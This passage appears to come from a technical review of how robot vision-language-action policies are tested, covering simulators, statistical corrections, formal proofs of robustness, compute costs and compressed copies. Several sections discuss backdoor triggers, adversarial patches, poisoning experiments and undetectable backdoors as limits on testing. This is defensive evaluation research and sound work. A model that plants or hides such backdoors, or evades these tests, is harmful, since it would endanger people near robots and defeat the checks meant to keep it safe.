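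Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator for tests that would be dangerous with people or fragile equipment. In one generated scene, the policy touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props, so they were not just errors of the video model. However, the model does sometimes create an object from nothing, and it has trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects.

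These errors have more time to accumulate in longer tasks. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (2026) introduces WorldArena, which trains its video model under conditions closer to those of a long rollout and uses a vision-language model as the judge. The paper evaluates eight generalist policies using 4,188 generated rollouts.

If a video model blurs an adversarial patch or changes a trigger's colour between frames, an attack that works on the real robot may fail in the simulation. A security tester would also have to check that the generated images preserve these details.

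### What the correlations establish

Pearson's correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit. RoboArena, in the table, is a benchmark that ranks generalist policies by their performance on real robots.

| Simulator | What the correlation compares | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Six checkpoints, average of three groups of tasks | 0.924 |
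| Veo | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 |
| POLARIS | Generalist policies, average over real scenes | 0.83 |
| POLARIS | Generalist policies, against RoboArena | 0.98 |
| WorldArena | Eight generalist policies, against RoboArena | 0.989 |

The number of policies matters more than the thousands of rollouts behind some of these figures, because each policy contributes only one data point to the correlation. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.92 from six policies has a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.989 from eight policies is much stronger evidence, with an interval from about 0.94 to 0.998. With only four policies, as in the Veo comparison, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

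The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. Three of SIMPLER's six checkpoints are the same model at different stages of training, including one from the beginning. It is easy to distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one in simulation, and this raises the correlation. Distinguishing two finished policies with similar success rates is much harder. SIMPLER is still a far better predictor of real success than comparing predicted actions with recorded ones, which had an average correlation with real success of only 0.308.

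Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore add a measure of ranking errors. For each policy, they find the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these gaps. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30%, and the simulator reverses the first two. The errors are 10, 10 and 0 points, so the average is 6.7. SIMPLER's average was 5.6 points, so its mistakes mostly involved policies of similar quality.

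Neither measure shows whether simulated success rates match real ones. If every simulated rate were half the real one, the correlation would still be 1 and the ranking perfect. A simulated success rate of 95% is therefore not evidence of 95% success on the robot, unless someone has measured how much the simulated and real rates differ.

Even when simulated and real results correlate well on ordinary tasks, the simulator may not predict the effect of attacks, as Lu and colleagues' results with projected light illustrate.

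### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A tester can measure a simulator's error by running some scenes both in simulation and on the robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this idea in a method called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form combines two averages:

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) in the paired scenes

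Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 further scenes, it succeeds 36 times on the robot and 31 times in simulation. The difference is 5/50, or 10 percentage points. Adding this to the 60% gives an estimated success rate of 70% on the robot.

How much this helps depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree in individual scenes. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

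variance of simulated results / 1,000 + variance of (real − simulated) / 50

If the real and simulated outcomes differ in only 7 of the 50 paired scenes, the standard error is about 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the 50 real trials alone. If they differ in 15 scenes, the standard error rises to 7.8 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. Running a million simulated scenes would hardly change the standard error in either case, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

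Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a diffusion policy and a fine-tuned π0, varying the objects and their starting positions. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for similarly tight bounds by more than 20% to 25%. With a 20% reduction, about 40 real trials could give bounds as tight as 50 would without SureSim. The saving is useful, but most of the evidence still has to come from the robot. The paired scenes also have to represent the scenes the claim covers, since a correction measured in good light may be wrong in the dark.

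### Triggers that never appear

A confidence bound applies only to the kind of scene the tester sampled, as Vincent and colleagues state for their own bound. Suppose a tester runs 300 clean rollouts without a failure and concludes that the policy fails less than 1% of the time. That can be correct for clean scenes even if a backdoor makes the policy fail every time its trigger appears.

If the trigger has probability q of appearing in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is:

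1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the probability q that a trial contains the trigger is 0.001, 300 trials have about a 26% chance of including it at least once. If q = 0, that chance is zero for any number of trials. If a clean policy and a backdoored one both succeed in 95% of trigger-free rollouts, any sequence of trigger-free results is equally probable under both, so no number of these results can help tell the policies apart. Simulated rollouts and edited images have the same limit unless one of them contains the trigger.

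A few trials can provide strong evidence once the tester suspects a particular trigger. If a policy normally succeeds in 95% of rollouts, the chance that it fails three times in a row is about 1 in 8,000. If it failed in three trials with a suspicious mug on the table and succeeded in alternating trials without it, that would be strong evidence that the mug affects the policy's performance, though not that the mug is a backdoor trigger.

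## What can be proved about a policy's behaviour?

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried, so it can rule out attacks that a search might miss. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks and small parts of large policies. For a complete VLA model, the available guarantees limit how far a particular kind of disturbance can change an action. None proves, without further assumptions, that the robot will complete its task.

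### One input, one action, one rollout

A guarantee for one input covers a single image or state reading, for example that changing an image's colour values by up to 8/255 each cannot move the output by more than 0.05. A guarantee for an action covers a range of situations, for example that the policy never commands forward movement when an obstacle is within 30 centimetres. A guarantee for a rollout covers the whole attempt, for example that the robot never hits the wall or that it finishes with the cup on the plate.

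Certifying every image from a successful rollout does not prove that the robot would succeed under attack. Suppose a tester records 300 images and proves for each one that an attacker can shift the hand's next position by at most half a millimetre. After the first shifted movement, the camera captures an image that is not among the 300, so no proof covers it. Even if a proof covered every new image, 300 shifts in the same direction could add up to 15 centimetres. To prove anything about the outcome, the tester also needs a model of how the arm and objects respond.

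Probabilistic guarantees weaken over a rollout too. If each of 38 action chunks stays within its limit with 99% probability, all 38 do so with at least 62% probability, or about 68% if the failures are independent.

### Passing bounds through a network

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every later value in the network. For example, if a unit computes y = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then y must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the action. If every action in that range is safe, then every input within the starting ranges leads to a safe action.

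The calculated range is usually too wide because the calculation drops information about how values depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods bound each value with a linear formula that keeps some of these dependencies.

Attention is hard to bound this way because it multiplies pairs of uncertain values, called queries and keys. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced linear bounds for these products. If a query value q and a key value k both lie between 0 and 1, one valid bound is q · k ≤ q. At q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0 but this bound allows 1. The bound q · k ≤ k is exact there but equally loose at q = 0 and k = 1. Taking the smaller of the two everywhere would be tighter, but the number of formulas would grow exponentially with the number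 of layers.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, keep a single formula by blending the two bounds:

q · k ≤ (1 − α) · q + α · k

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for the values that give the narrowest final range. The team tested this on text classifiers with up to six layers, allowing the vector for one word to change. With six layers, the largest change they could certify was up to 3.6 times as large as with the older method. On one of the two data sets, the average time per task rose from 5.8 seconds for one layer to 974 seconds for six.

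If the bounds are too loose, the calculated range can include an unsafe output that the network never produces, so a failed proof is not evidence that a policy is unsafe. The errors also build up, because a wide range at one layer widens the ranges at the next. OpenVLA has seven billion weights, and an attacker can change thousands of pixels at once, so computing a useful bound for the whole model is far beyond current methods.

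Decision Transformers are a more realistic target for proof. Those that Dai and colleagues attacked are smaller than the largest text classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested, which have six layers and a width of 512. However, Liu and colleagues did not test control policies, and their classifiers use a simplified normalisation step, so their method might need adapting.

Better algorithms may not solve the problem for every network. Goldwasser and colleagues can plant undetectable backdoors in certain simple networks. A practical verifier cannot certify the clean version of such a network against input changes the size of the backdoor's trigger, because the certificate would distinguish it from the backdoored version.

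*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives an upper limit, which applies to every VLA model, on the sum of a policy's capability and its robustness, both measured in units of information. The limit is about 1,000 units too loose to predict the performance of current models, so it has little practical use.

### Verifying a small safety module

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the policy into two networks. A large controller processes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 units receives this list and readings from distance or position sensors, then selects the action.

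The researchers verify only the safety module. They require, for example, that it never choose "forward" when the distance sensor detects an obstacle close ahead, whatever numbers the controller sends. In principle, such a proof holds even if an adversarial image misleads the controller or the controller contains a backdoor.

The verifier certifies the part of the module's input space where the requirements hold. Elsewhere, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The table shows the results in simulation. A violation is a collision or a breach of the workspace boundary.

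| Task | Share of inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test arena | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor navigation, VLA controller | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

No violations occurred with the shield. It replaced at most 1.13% of actions, but the VLA controller's success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

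The certificate is itself statistical. The verifier allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence, and a robot might spend much of its time in that small part. Corsi and colleagues therefore bound the share of time steps with a violation:

share of steps ≤ 0.005 × certified share × d

Here d is the ratio of how often the robot encounters its most common inputs to how often it would if all inputs were equally likely. For indoor navigation with the custom controller, the bound is about 0.4% if d is 1 and 39% if d is 100. The guarantee applies to whole rollouts, but it covers only the listed safety requirements, not success at the task.

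The proof does not cover the controller, the accuracy of the sensors, the physical effect of each action, or hazards that the sensors cannot measure, such as a glass placed too close to the edge of a table. On a real wheeled robot, none of 18 episodes with the shield ended in a collision, compared with 27.8% without it. Zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. All the tasks were navigation with three or four possible actions, so they don't show whether the method would work for a robot arm.

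### Propagating sets through a small interface

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies shifts of a fixed camera by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis. In the policy, a frozen image encoder turns two camera views into 1,024 features. A linear layer compresses these to 32 numbers, and a small network without attention computes the next ten actions from them.

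The proof starts at the 32 numbers. To choose the input set, the researchers measured how far camera shifts moved these numbers in held-out scenes and took the 95th percentile, 0.240. They then passed the set of all vectors within 0.240 of the normal one in every coordinate through the small network as a zonotope:

x = c + Gβ, with every component of β between −1 and 1

The vector c is the centre of the set, and the columns of G are the directions in which it extends. A linear layer transforms c and G exactly, and only some of the ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, add an approximation error. The resulting set contains every action the network can produce from the input set.

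For a policy trained in the usual way, this set was too large to be useful. Huang and colleagues therefore added the set's width to the training loss, a method they call set-based training. With this method, the set was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest deviation found by attacking the policy, compared with more than 500 times for the other training methods.

The proof does not cover the encoder or the link between the camera's position and the 32 numbers. Depending on the training run, between 76% and 100% of the test groups stayed inside the assumed input set, so the proof did not always apply. The researchers state that an end-to-end guarantee would require a proven map from camera positions to the interface.

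A narrow set of actions is not enough to make a policy useful. In one test, set-based training reached 85% success both with and without camera shifts on only three of ten LIBERO tasks, and the comparison method did so on one.

### Calibrating the size of an error

Because the proven sets are still wide, the main result in Huang and colleagues' study comes from measured errors. They use conformal calibration, which turns a sample of errors into a limit for the next one. They took 200 starting positions, drew one random camera shift for each, and recorded the largest change in any action over 16 stored states. They then sorted the 200 results and took number k as the limit:

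k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 200 and α = 0.01, k is 199, so the limit is the second-largest error. The error for a new starting position and a new random camera shift stays within this limit with at least 99% probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The median limit over three training runs was 0.111 with set-based training and 0.191 with ordinary fine-tuning. Calibrating the propagated bounds in the same way gave about 1.9 and 950, respectively.

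The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. This holds if all the cases are drawn independently from the same conditions. If the camera slips by 5 degrees after calibration, the conditions have changed and the guarantee no longer applies.

An attacker can also break the assumption within the permitted range by choosing one of the rare shifts that cause the largest errors. In a related experiment, gradient attacks on the 32 numbers changed the actions of the set-trained policies by 0.104 to 0.188, exceeding the 99% limit in two of three training runs. The attacks changed the numbers directly, so a real camera shift might not produce the same values.

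The limit also does not cover closed-loop drift. The 16 states for each start came from recorded rollouts, and only the camera's position changed. The 99% therefore applies to actions at those states, not to the path the robot would follow with a shifted camera.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Patil and colleagues used as a defence, can also provide a proof, and it needs only black-box access. Instead of averaging the outputs for the noisy copies, the tester takes the majority answer. With two possible answers, no change to the original image smaller than R can alter the majority:

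R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32.

The worst case is a flat boundary between the two answers, because with any other boundary, overturning the majority would take at least as large a change to the image. If 90% of the noisy copies lie on one side of a flat boundary, the original image is 1.28 standard deviations from it, or 0.32. Moving the image that far towards the boundary makes the vote a tie.

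R measures the change to the whole image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, so a radius of 0.32 does not cover even this one-pixel change. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives a total change of about 12.

The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number of queries. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the 95% lower bound on p is about 0.84 and the certified radius falls to 0.24. If 9,000 of 10,000 agree, the radius is 0.31.

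A model that generates text or action tokens can give many different answers, so there may be no majority answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, the "oracle", to sort the outputs into classes. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, each command can be a class. For free text, the oracle groups answers with the same meaning or labels them harmful or harmless.

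The oracle makes mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of the answers and q is the lower bound from its counts, the corrected lower bound is:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For q above 0.5, leaving out the correction only makes the certified radius smaller. But this assumes that the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose the correct command appears in only 40% of copies, and the oracle accepts all of those and 40% of the rest. It would then accept 64% of copies, and the command would wrongly appear to have a majority.

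Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries per input. Seferis and colleagues tested it on a vision-language model that had to keep refusing harmful requests when someone altered the image. They found that 100 queries gave about half the radius of 10,000. On four data-centre graphics cards, 100 queries took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. The experiments did not include a robot, and the method does not cover changes to the wording.

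Noise can also go inside the network. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) add it just before the first attention layer of an image classifier. Attention has no general limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, so noise added after it would not support a certificate. The classifier has to be trained with this noise.

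Smoothing can provide a guarantee for a whole rollout if the proof concerns the total reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds noise to every observation and proves that the total reward stays above a threshold, even if an attacker who adapts to the policy changes some of its actions. Its experiments used simple tasks such as Pong and pole balancing. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the attacker's total change across all frames, so a longer episode leaves a smaller allowed change for each frame. The study also found that too much noise lowers the reward.

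### Masking every possible patch

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, use masks to defend against patches of any pattern up to a fixed size. Square masks 75 pixels wide, placed 38 pixels apart, completely cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide with at least one mask. At each policy call, the method works as follows:

1. It covers part of the image with one mask and computes the action.
2. It adds each possible second mask in turn and computes the action again.
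3. If all these actions are close enough to the one from step 1, it executes that action and marks the call as certified.
4. Otherwise it tries another first mask. If none passes, the robot executes an uncertified action.

One of the second masks must hide the whole patch, so a certified action is always close to one the policy would choose with the patch hidden. The proof applies to each new image as the robot receives it, so certification isn't limited to recorded images. If every call passes, the guarantee covers every action in the rollout, even if the patch moves.

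It still does not prove that the task succeeds. Proving that also requires assuming that the robot succeeds whenever all its actions stay close to those it would take without the patch. Lu and colleagues state this assumption but do not prove it for their tasks. Their "certified success" therefore counts rollouts that passed every check and also succeeded when run. The table gives averages under patch attacks on LIBERO.

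| Policy | Success with the defence | Certified success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.00% | 82.50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes were certified.

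Conformal calibration on clean episodes sets how close the actions must be. The researchers chose α = 0.5, a strict setting at which about half of new clean episodes should pass if they resemble the calibration episodes. Yet 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts under attack both passed and succeeded. This may be because the test rollouts differed from the calibration episodes, or because many episodes had identical scores.

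In principle, the proof also covers a backdoor whose trigger fits under a mask, because it does not depend on the patch's content or how the policy was trained. It does not cover a trigger that is a larger object, a word in the instruction or a particular arm position. The experiments included only adversarial patches and textures.

### Proofs for an unchanged checkpoint

A tester who cannot retrain the policy has fewer options:

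| Method | Works with unchanged weights? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Yes | The network is small |
| Separate safety module | No | The policy is built and trained around the module |
| Set propagation through an interface | No | The policy has a new interface and set-based training |
| Conformal calibration | Yes | Later conditions resemble the calibration conditions |
| Randomised smoothing at the input | Yes | The policy works on noisy images and its outputs form classes |
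| Masking | Yes, for three of the four policies tested | The policy works with parts of the image hidden |

With smoothing and masking, the certificate covers the checkpoint together with the voting or masking procedure, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the user runs the checkpoint alone. Some policies, such as RD-VLA in Trinh and colleagues' tests, tolerate noise too poorly for smoothing, so a certificate for the majority answer could guarantee a wrong action.

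## How do model size and training cost limit the tests?

A machine with eight data-centre graphics cards can run 100,000 simulated rollouts of many VLA models in two or three days, so size alone rarely rules out ordinary testing. Cost seriously limits testing when a test requires dozens of training runs, mathematical bounds on a large network or thousands of attempts on a real arm. Outside testers also cannot run several of the cheapest tests if the developer keeps the weights private.

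### Weights, memory and training time

The table shows how much memory the weights of four policies use. Running a policy with 16-bit numbers takes two bytes per weight. Training every weight with Adam, a common optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores gradients, their running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. Activations use additional memory.

| Policy | Weights | Memory to run | Memory to train in full |
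|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer on D4RL | about 0.6 million | 0.001 GB | 0.01 GB |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 0.9 GB | 7 GB |
| π0.5 | 3.36 billion | 6.7 GB | 54 GB |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.54 billion | 15 GB | 121 GB |

The memory figures and the size of the Decision Transformer that Chen and colleagues trained were calculated. The weight counts for SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come from Sawada and Kasahara, who also list 4.14 billion weights for π0.5. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) count only 3.36 billion for π0.5 in *LoopQ*, a benchmark of compressed policies, and that count matches the size of their 16-bit file. In the LoopQ tests, GR00T N1.5 used slightly less memory than π0.5. An H100, the graphics card used in most of these experiments, typically has 80 GB of memory, so training OpenVLA-OFT in full requires at least two.

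Decision Transformers take little compute to train. Most of the runs in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. *Graph Decision Transformer* (2023) reports 8 to 20 hours per model, or 24 to 60 hours for the usual three random seeds.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Chen and colleagues trained on 6.4 million short sequences. For OpenVLA-OFT, which processes about 600 tokens per example, the same number of examples would require:

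6 × 7.54 billion × 600 × 6.4 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations

At 400 trillion operations per second, a good sustained rate for an H100, this takes about 120 hours on one card. This excludes the earlier training of the vision-language model and the robot pretraining, so building such a policy from scratch takes far more computation. The estimate is also optimistic, since the same formula gives about a minute on an A100 for the small Decision Transformer, whereas real runs take hours, probably because loading data, launching many small operations and running evaluation episodes take up most of the time.

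### What each test costs

The next table compares the main kinds of test. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU. The calculated figures assume the same rate of 400 trillion operations per second, except where they build on a reported time. They are therefore closer to lower limits than to forecasts.

| Test | Policy and hardware | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | π0.5, one H100 | 0.03 s compiled, 0.12 s uncompiled | Reported |
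| Gradient with respect to the image | π0.5, one H100 | about 0.06 s | Calculated as two compiled forward passes |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on 100,000 examples | OpenVLA-OFT, H100 | 1.3 GPU-hours | Calculated |
| Sparse autoencoder for one layer, 10 million activation vectors | OpenVLA-OFT, H100 | about 40 seconds, plus 6 minutes to record the activations | Calculated for 32,768 features |
| Simulated rollout | OpenVLA-OFT, H100 | about 10 GPU-seconds | Calculated from reported machine time |
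| Real rollout | Any, one arm | 2 minutes, including the reset | Assumed |
| Full retraining | Decision Transformer, one A100 | 10–15 hours | Reported |
| Full retraining on 6.4 million examples | OpenVLA-OFT, H100 | 120 GPU-hours | Calculated, without pretraining |

An attacker who takes ten gradient steps for every image does about twenty times the computation of an ordinary policy call, which is practical for a few hundred rollouts. Checking the sparse autoencoder takes longer than training it, because a tester has to run the policy with reconstructed activations to see whether the policy still works. With 500 rollouts per layer, this check takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, over ten times the calculated training time.

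Low-rank fine-tuning freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 32, B and A together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. The memory for gradients and optimiser values shrinks in proportion, so the job can fit on a single card. Computation falls by only about a third, because gradients still have to pass through the frozen layers.

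A tester can use this method to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the policy and see whether a detector catches it, or to check whether clean fine-tuning weakens a suspected one. The second check is limited because a full update might remove a backdoor that survives a low-rank update.

### A budget of 105,000 rollouts

LIBERO-RIG, the hardware-fault benchmark by Cui and colleagues, has 210 conditions with 500 episodes each:

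210 × 500 = 105,000 rollouts per policy

The simulated arm normally receives 20 commands per second, so the usual limits of 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps for the four LIBERO suites allow 11, 14, 15 and 26 seconds, or 16.5 seconds on average. If every attempt ran to its limit, the arm would move for about 480 hours, or 20 days. The same tests on a real arm, at two minutes per attempt, would take 3,500 hours, or more than 430 eight-hour working days.

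Simulators shorten testing by running many attempts in parallel. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, Cui and colleagues needed 36 hours for OpenVLA-OFT and 63 hours for π0.5, including 2,000 rollouts without faults, some idle time and reruns. One GPU typically ran the policy while the other seven ran the simulation.

MolmoAct, with about seven billion weights, took about 5,900 machine-hours for the same programme, over 160 times as long as the similarly sized OpenVLA-OFT. MolmoAct generates a written reasoning trace and its actions token by token, whereas OpenVLA-OFT produces a whole chunk of actions in one pass. X-VLA has 0.9 billion weights but took 40 hours, slightly longer than OpenVLA-OFT. The number of sequential passes can therefore affect running time much more than the number of weights.

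Extra rollouts also add less information when they repeat the same tasks. At the middle severity, Cui and colleagues had 168,000 episodes and an average success rate of 76.7%. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval from 76.5% to 76.9%. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and each suite has only ten tasks. Allowing for this widens the interval about twelvefold, to between 74.2% and 78.9%. A tester with spare computing time would learn more from new tasks than from more attempts at the old ones.

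### Tests that scale badly

Poisoning experiments multiply quickly. In the TrojanTO study, Dai and colleagues applied three attacks, each with three target actions, to each of their 54 clean policies, for a total of 486 experiments.

Repeating the design with policies the size of OpenVLA-OFT would take about 7,400 GPU-hours of training, at 120 GPU-hours for each clean policy and 1.9 for each attack. The attack figure assumes full fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. Running 100 test episodes on each of the 486 altered policies would add only about 130 GPU-hours. A team could avoid most of this computation by starting from one public checkpoint, but it would then have no evidence about how the results vary between training runs.

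Each test of how training data affects a policy also requires training another policy. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly altered cameras. Robustness to camera changes improved on two suites, but success on the unaltered Long suite fell to 69%. Training on a second data mixture raised success on that suite to 85% but lost most of the gains in camera robustness. Neither version beat the original policy overall, and the comparison took two training runs and two rounds of testing.

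Proofs also scale badly, because their bounds become looser as well as slower to compute with each added layer. A faster computer would therefore not make them useful for a whole VLA model. Randomised smoothing does not analyse the internal layers, but it needs many queries. With 10,000 noisy copies per image and 0.03 seconds per copy, one certified decision by π0.5 takes about five minutes. A 300-step attempt with a new decision every five steps would take five hours, although processing several copies at once would shorten this.

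### Testing a compressed copy

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. In the simplest method, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values, so 0.237 becomes 0.2 if the values are 0.1 apart. A tester with a small graphics card may have no other way to run a large policy. In Bukhari and colleagues' tests, 4-bit versions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's peak memory from 15.6 GiB to between 5.4 and 6.5 GiB.

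All 14 compressed versions of π0.5 ran slower on an H100 than the 16-bit version on the same software, because the card has to convert the weights back or use less efficient routines. The compressed layers also account for little of the running time. Every method left the action expert in 16 bits, and it takes 63% of the card's working time despite having only 13% of the weights. Compiling the uncompressed policy made it 3.8 times as fast, so that is the better first step for a tester who needs more rollouts.

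A compressed model can match the original on clean tasks and still be less robust. Bukhari and colleagues tested both versions on the same LIBERO-Plus variants. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate. ActQuant and QuantVLA are compression methods designed for VLA models, while AWQ is a general method.

| Policy | Compression | Clean LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
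| π0.5 | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| π0.5 | Rounding, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Plain rounding to 8 bits caused no measurable loss on any of the four policies tested, so it is the safest choice for a test copy. With fewer bits, the result depends on which numbers the method compresses. In *Quantize by Doing* (2026), policies with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, against 75.0% at full precision, but performance collapsed with 4-bit activations. *HBVLA* (2026) reports losses of 12.5 to 23.4 percentage points on real-robot tasks with weights of about one bit, and identifies the action head as the most sensitive part. In *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026), a 2-bit version of GR00T N1.7 calibrated in closed-loop runs still came within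 1.4 points of full precision under perturbations.

Comparing the actions of the compressed and uncompressed versions on recorded images would take much less computation than running rollouts, but it predicts little about success. Bukhari and colleagues found that action error on π0.5 differed roughly 20-fold among the general compression methods, but success did not differ. The software running the model can also affect the results. The same uncompressed π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-Plus with one program than with another, while the clean scores were about equal. A tester therefore has to run both versions on the same software, or they may attribute to compression a difference caused by the software.

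These experiments cover only ordinary perturbations, so they do not show whether a backdoor or an adversarial patch works as well on a compressed copy as on the original. An attack found on the copy must still be confirmed on the original, and a failed attack on the copy is weak evidence that the original is safe.

### Are larger policies more robust?

Comparisons between existing policies show no simple relation between size and robustness. The table gives the success rates Cui and colleagues reported, both without faults and averaged over all the hardware faults they tested.

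| Policy | Weights | No faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 97.6% | 71.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | about 2 billion | 97.3% | 80.8% |
| π0.5 | 3.36 billion | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| MolmoAct | about 7 billion | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.54 billion | 96.6% | 76.1% |

Policies of the same size can have very different success rates. In Bukhari and colleagues' tests on the same LIBERO-Plus variants, UniVLA succeeded on 52.5% and OpenVLA-OFT on 73.1%, though both have 7.54 billion weights.

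At the other extreme, Sawada and Kasahara measured 93.9% clean success for MINERVA, which has only 0.54 million weights. UniVLA, with about 14,000 times as many, had the same score. But MINERVA receives a task number instead of a written instruction, so it doesn't have to interpret language. PredVLA, with 0.68 million weights, does take written instructions. It handled several physical changes fairly well, but its performance collapsed when the wording changed, and it succeeded in at most 1.2% of attempts under six changes at once.

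These policies also differ in training data, architecture and how they produce actions, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size. Doing so would require training one design on the same data at several sizes, which is itself expensive.

The same uncertainty affects security results from small models. A larger policy might tolerate pruning better than Dai and colleagues' Decision Transformers did, but its spare capacity could make a backdoor harder to find. Small models are useful for developing a test and learning how an attack works, but testers have to measure the success rate of an attack or a repair again on the large policy.

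### Testing without the weights

If a developer offers a policy only through a network interface, an outside tester has only black-box access. The tester can still use rollouts, trial-and-error attacks, masking and randomised smoothing if the interface accepts enough queries, but cannot use gradient attacks, probes, sparse autoencoders or weight comparisons. The tester can compress or fine-tune the policy only if the developer provides that service.

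Testers can compute an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, but this only partly substitutes for computing the attack on the closed model itself. Fu and colleagues' patches transferred to some unfamiliar policies and hardly at all to others, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that the closed policy is robust. The tester also needs the developer to keep the version fixed, because an update halfway through 105,000 rollouts would mix results from two policies.

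Public weights do not guarantee that outsiders can check a published claim either. Bukhari and colleagues examined four public releases of compression methods for VLA models and could measure the speed of only one. QuantVLA's published results include π0.5, but its released code supports only GR00T. Sawada and Kasahara found a similar mismatch with SmolVLA, whose public LIBERO checkpoint had received one eighth of the training used for the published result. It succeeded in 76.35% of clean attempts, compared with the published 87.3%. A tester who used the published score as the baseline would have wrongly attributed that 11-point difference to a perturbation.
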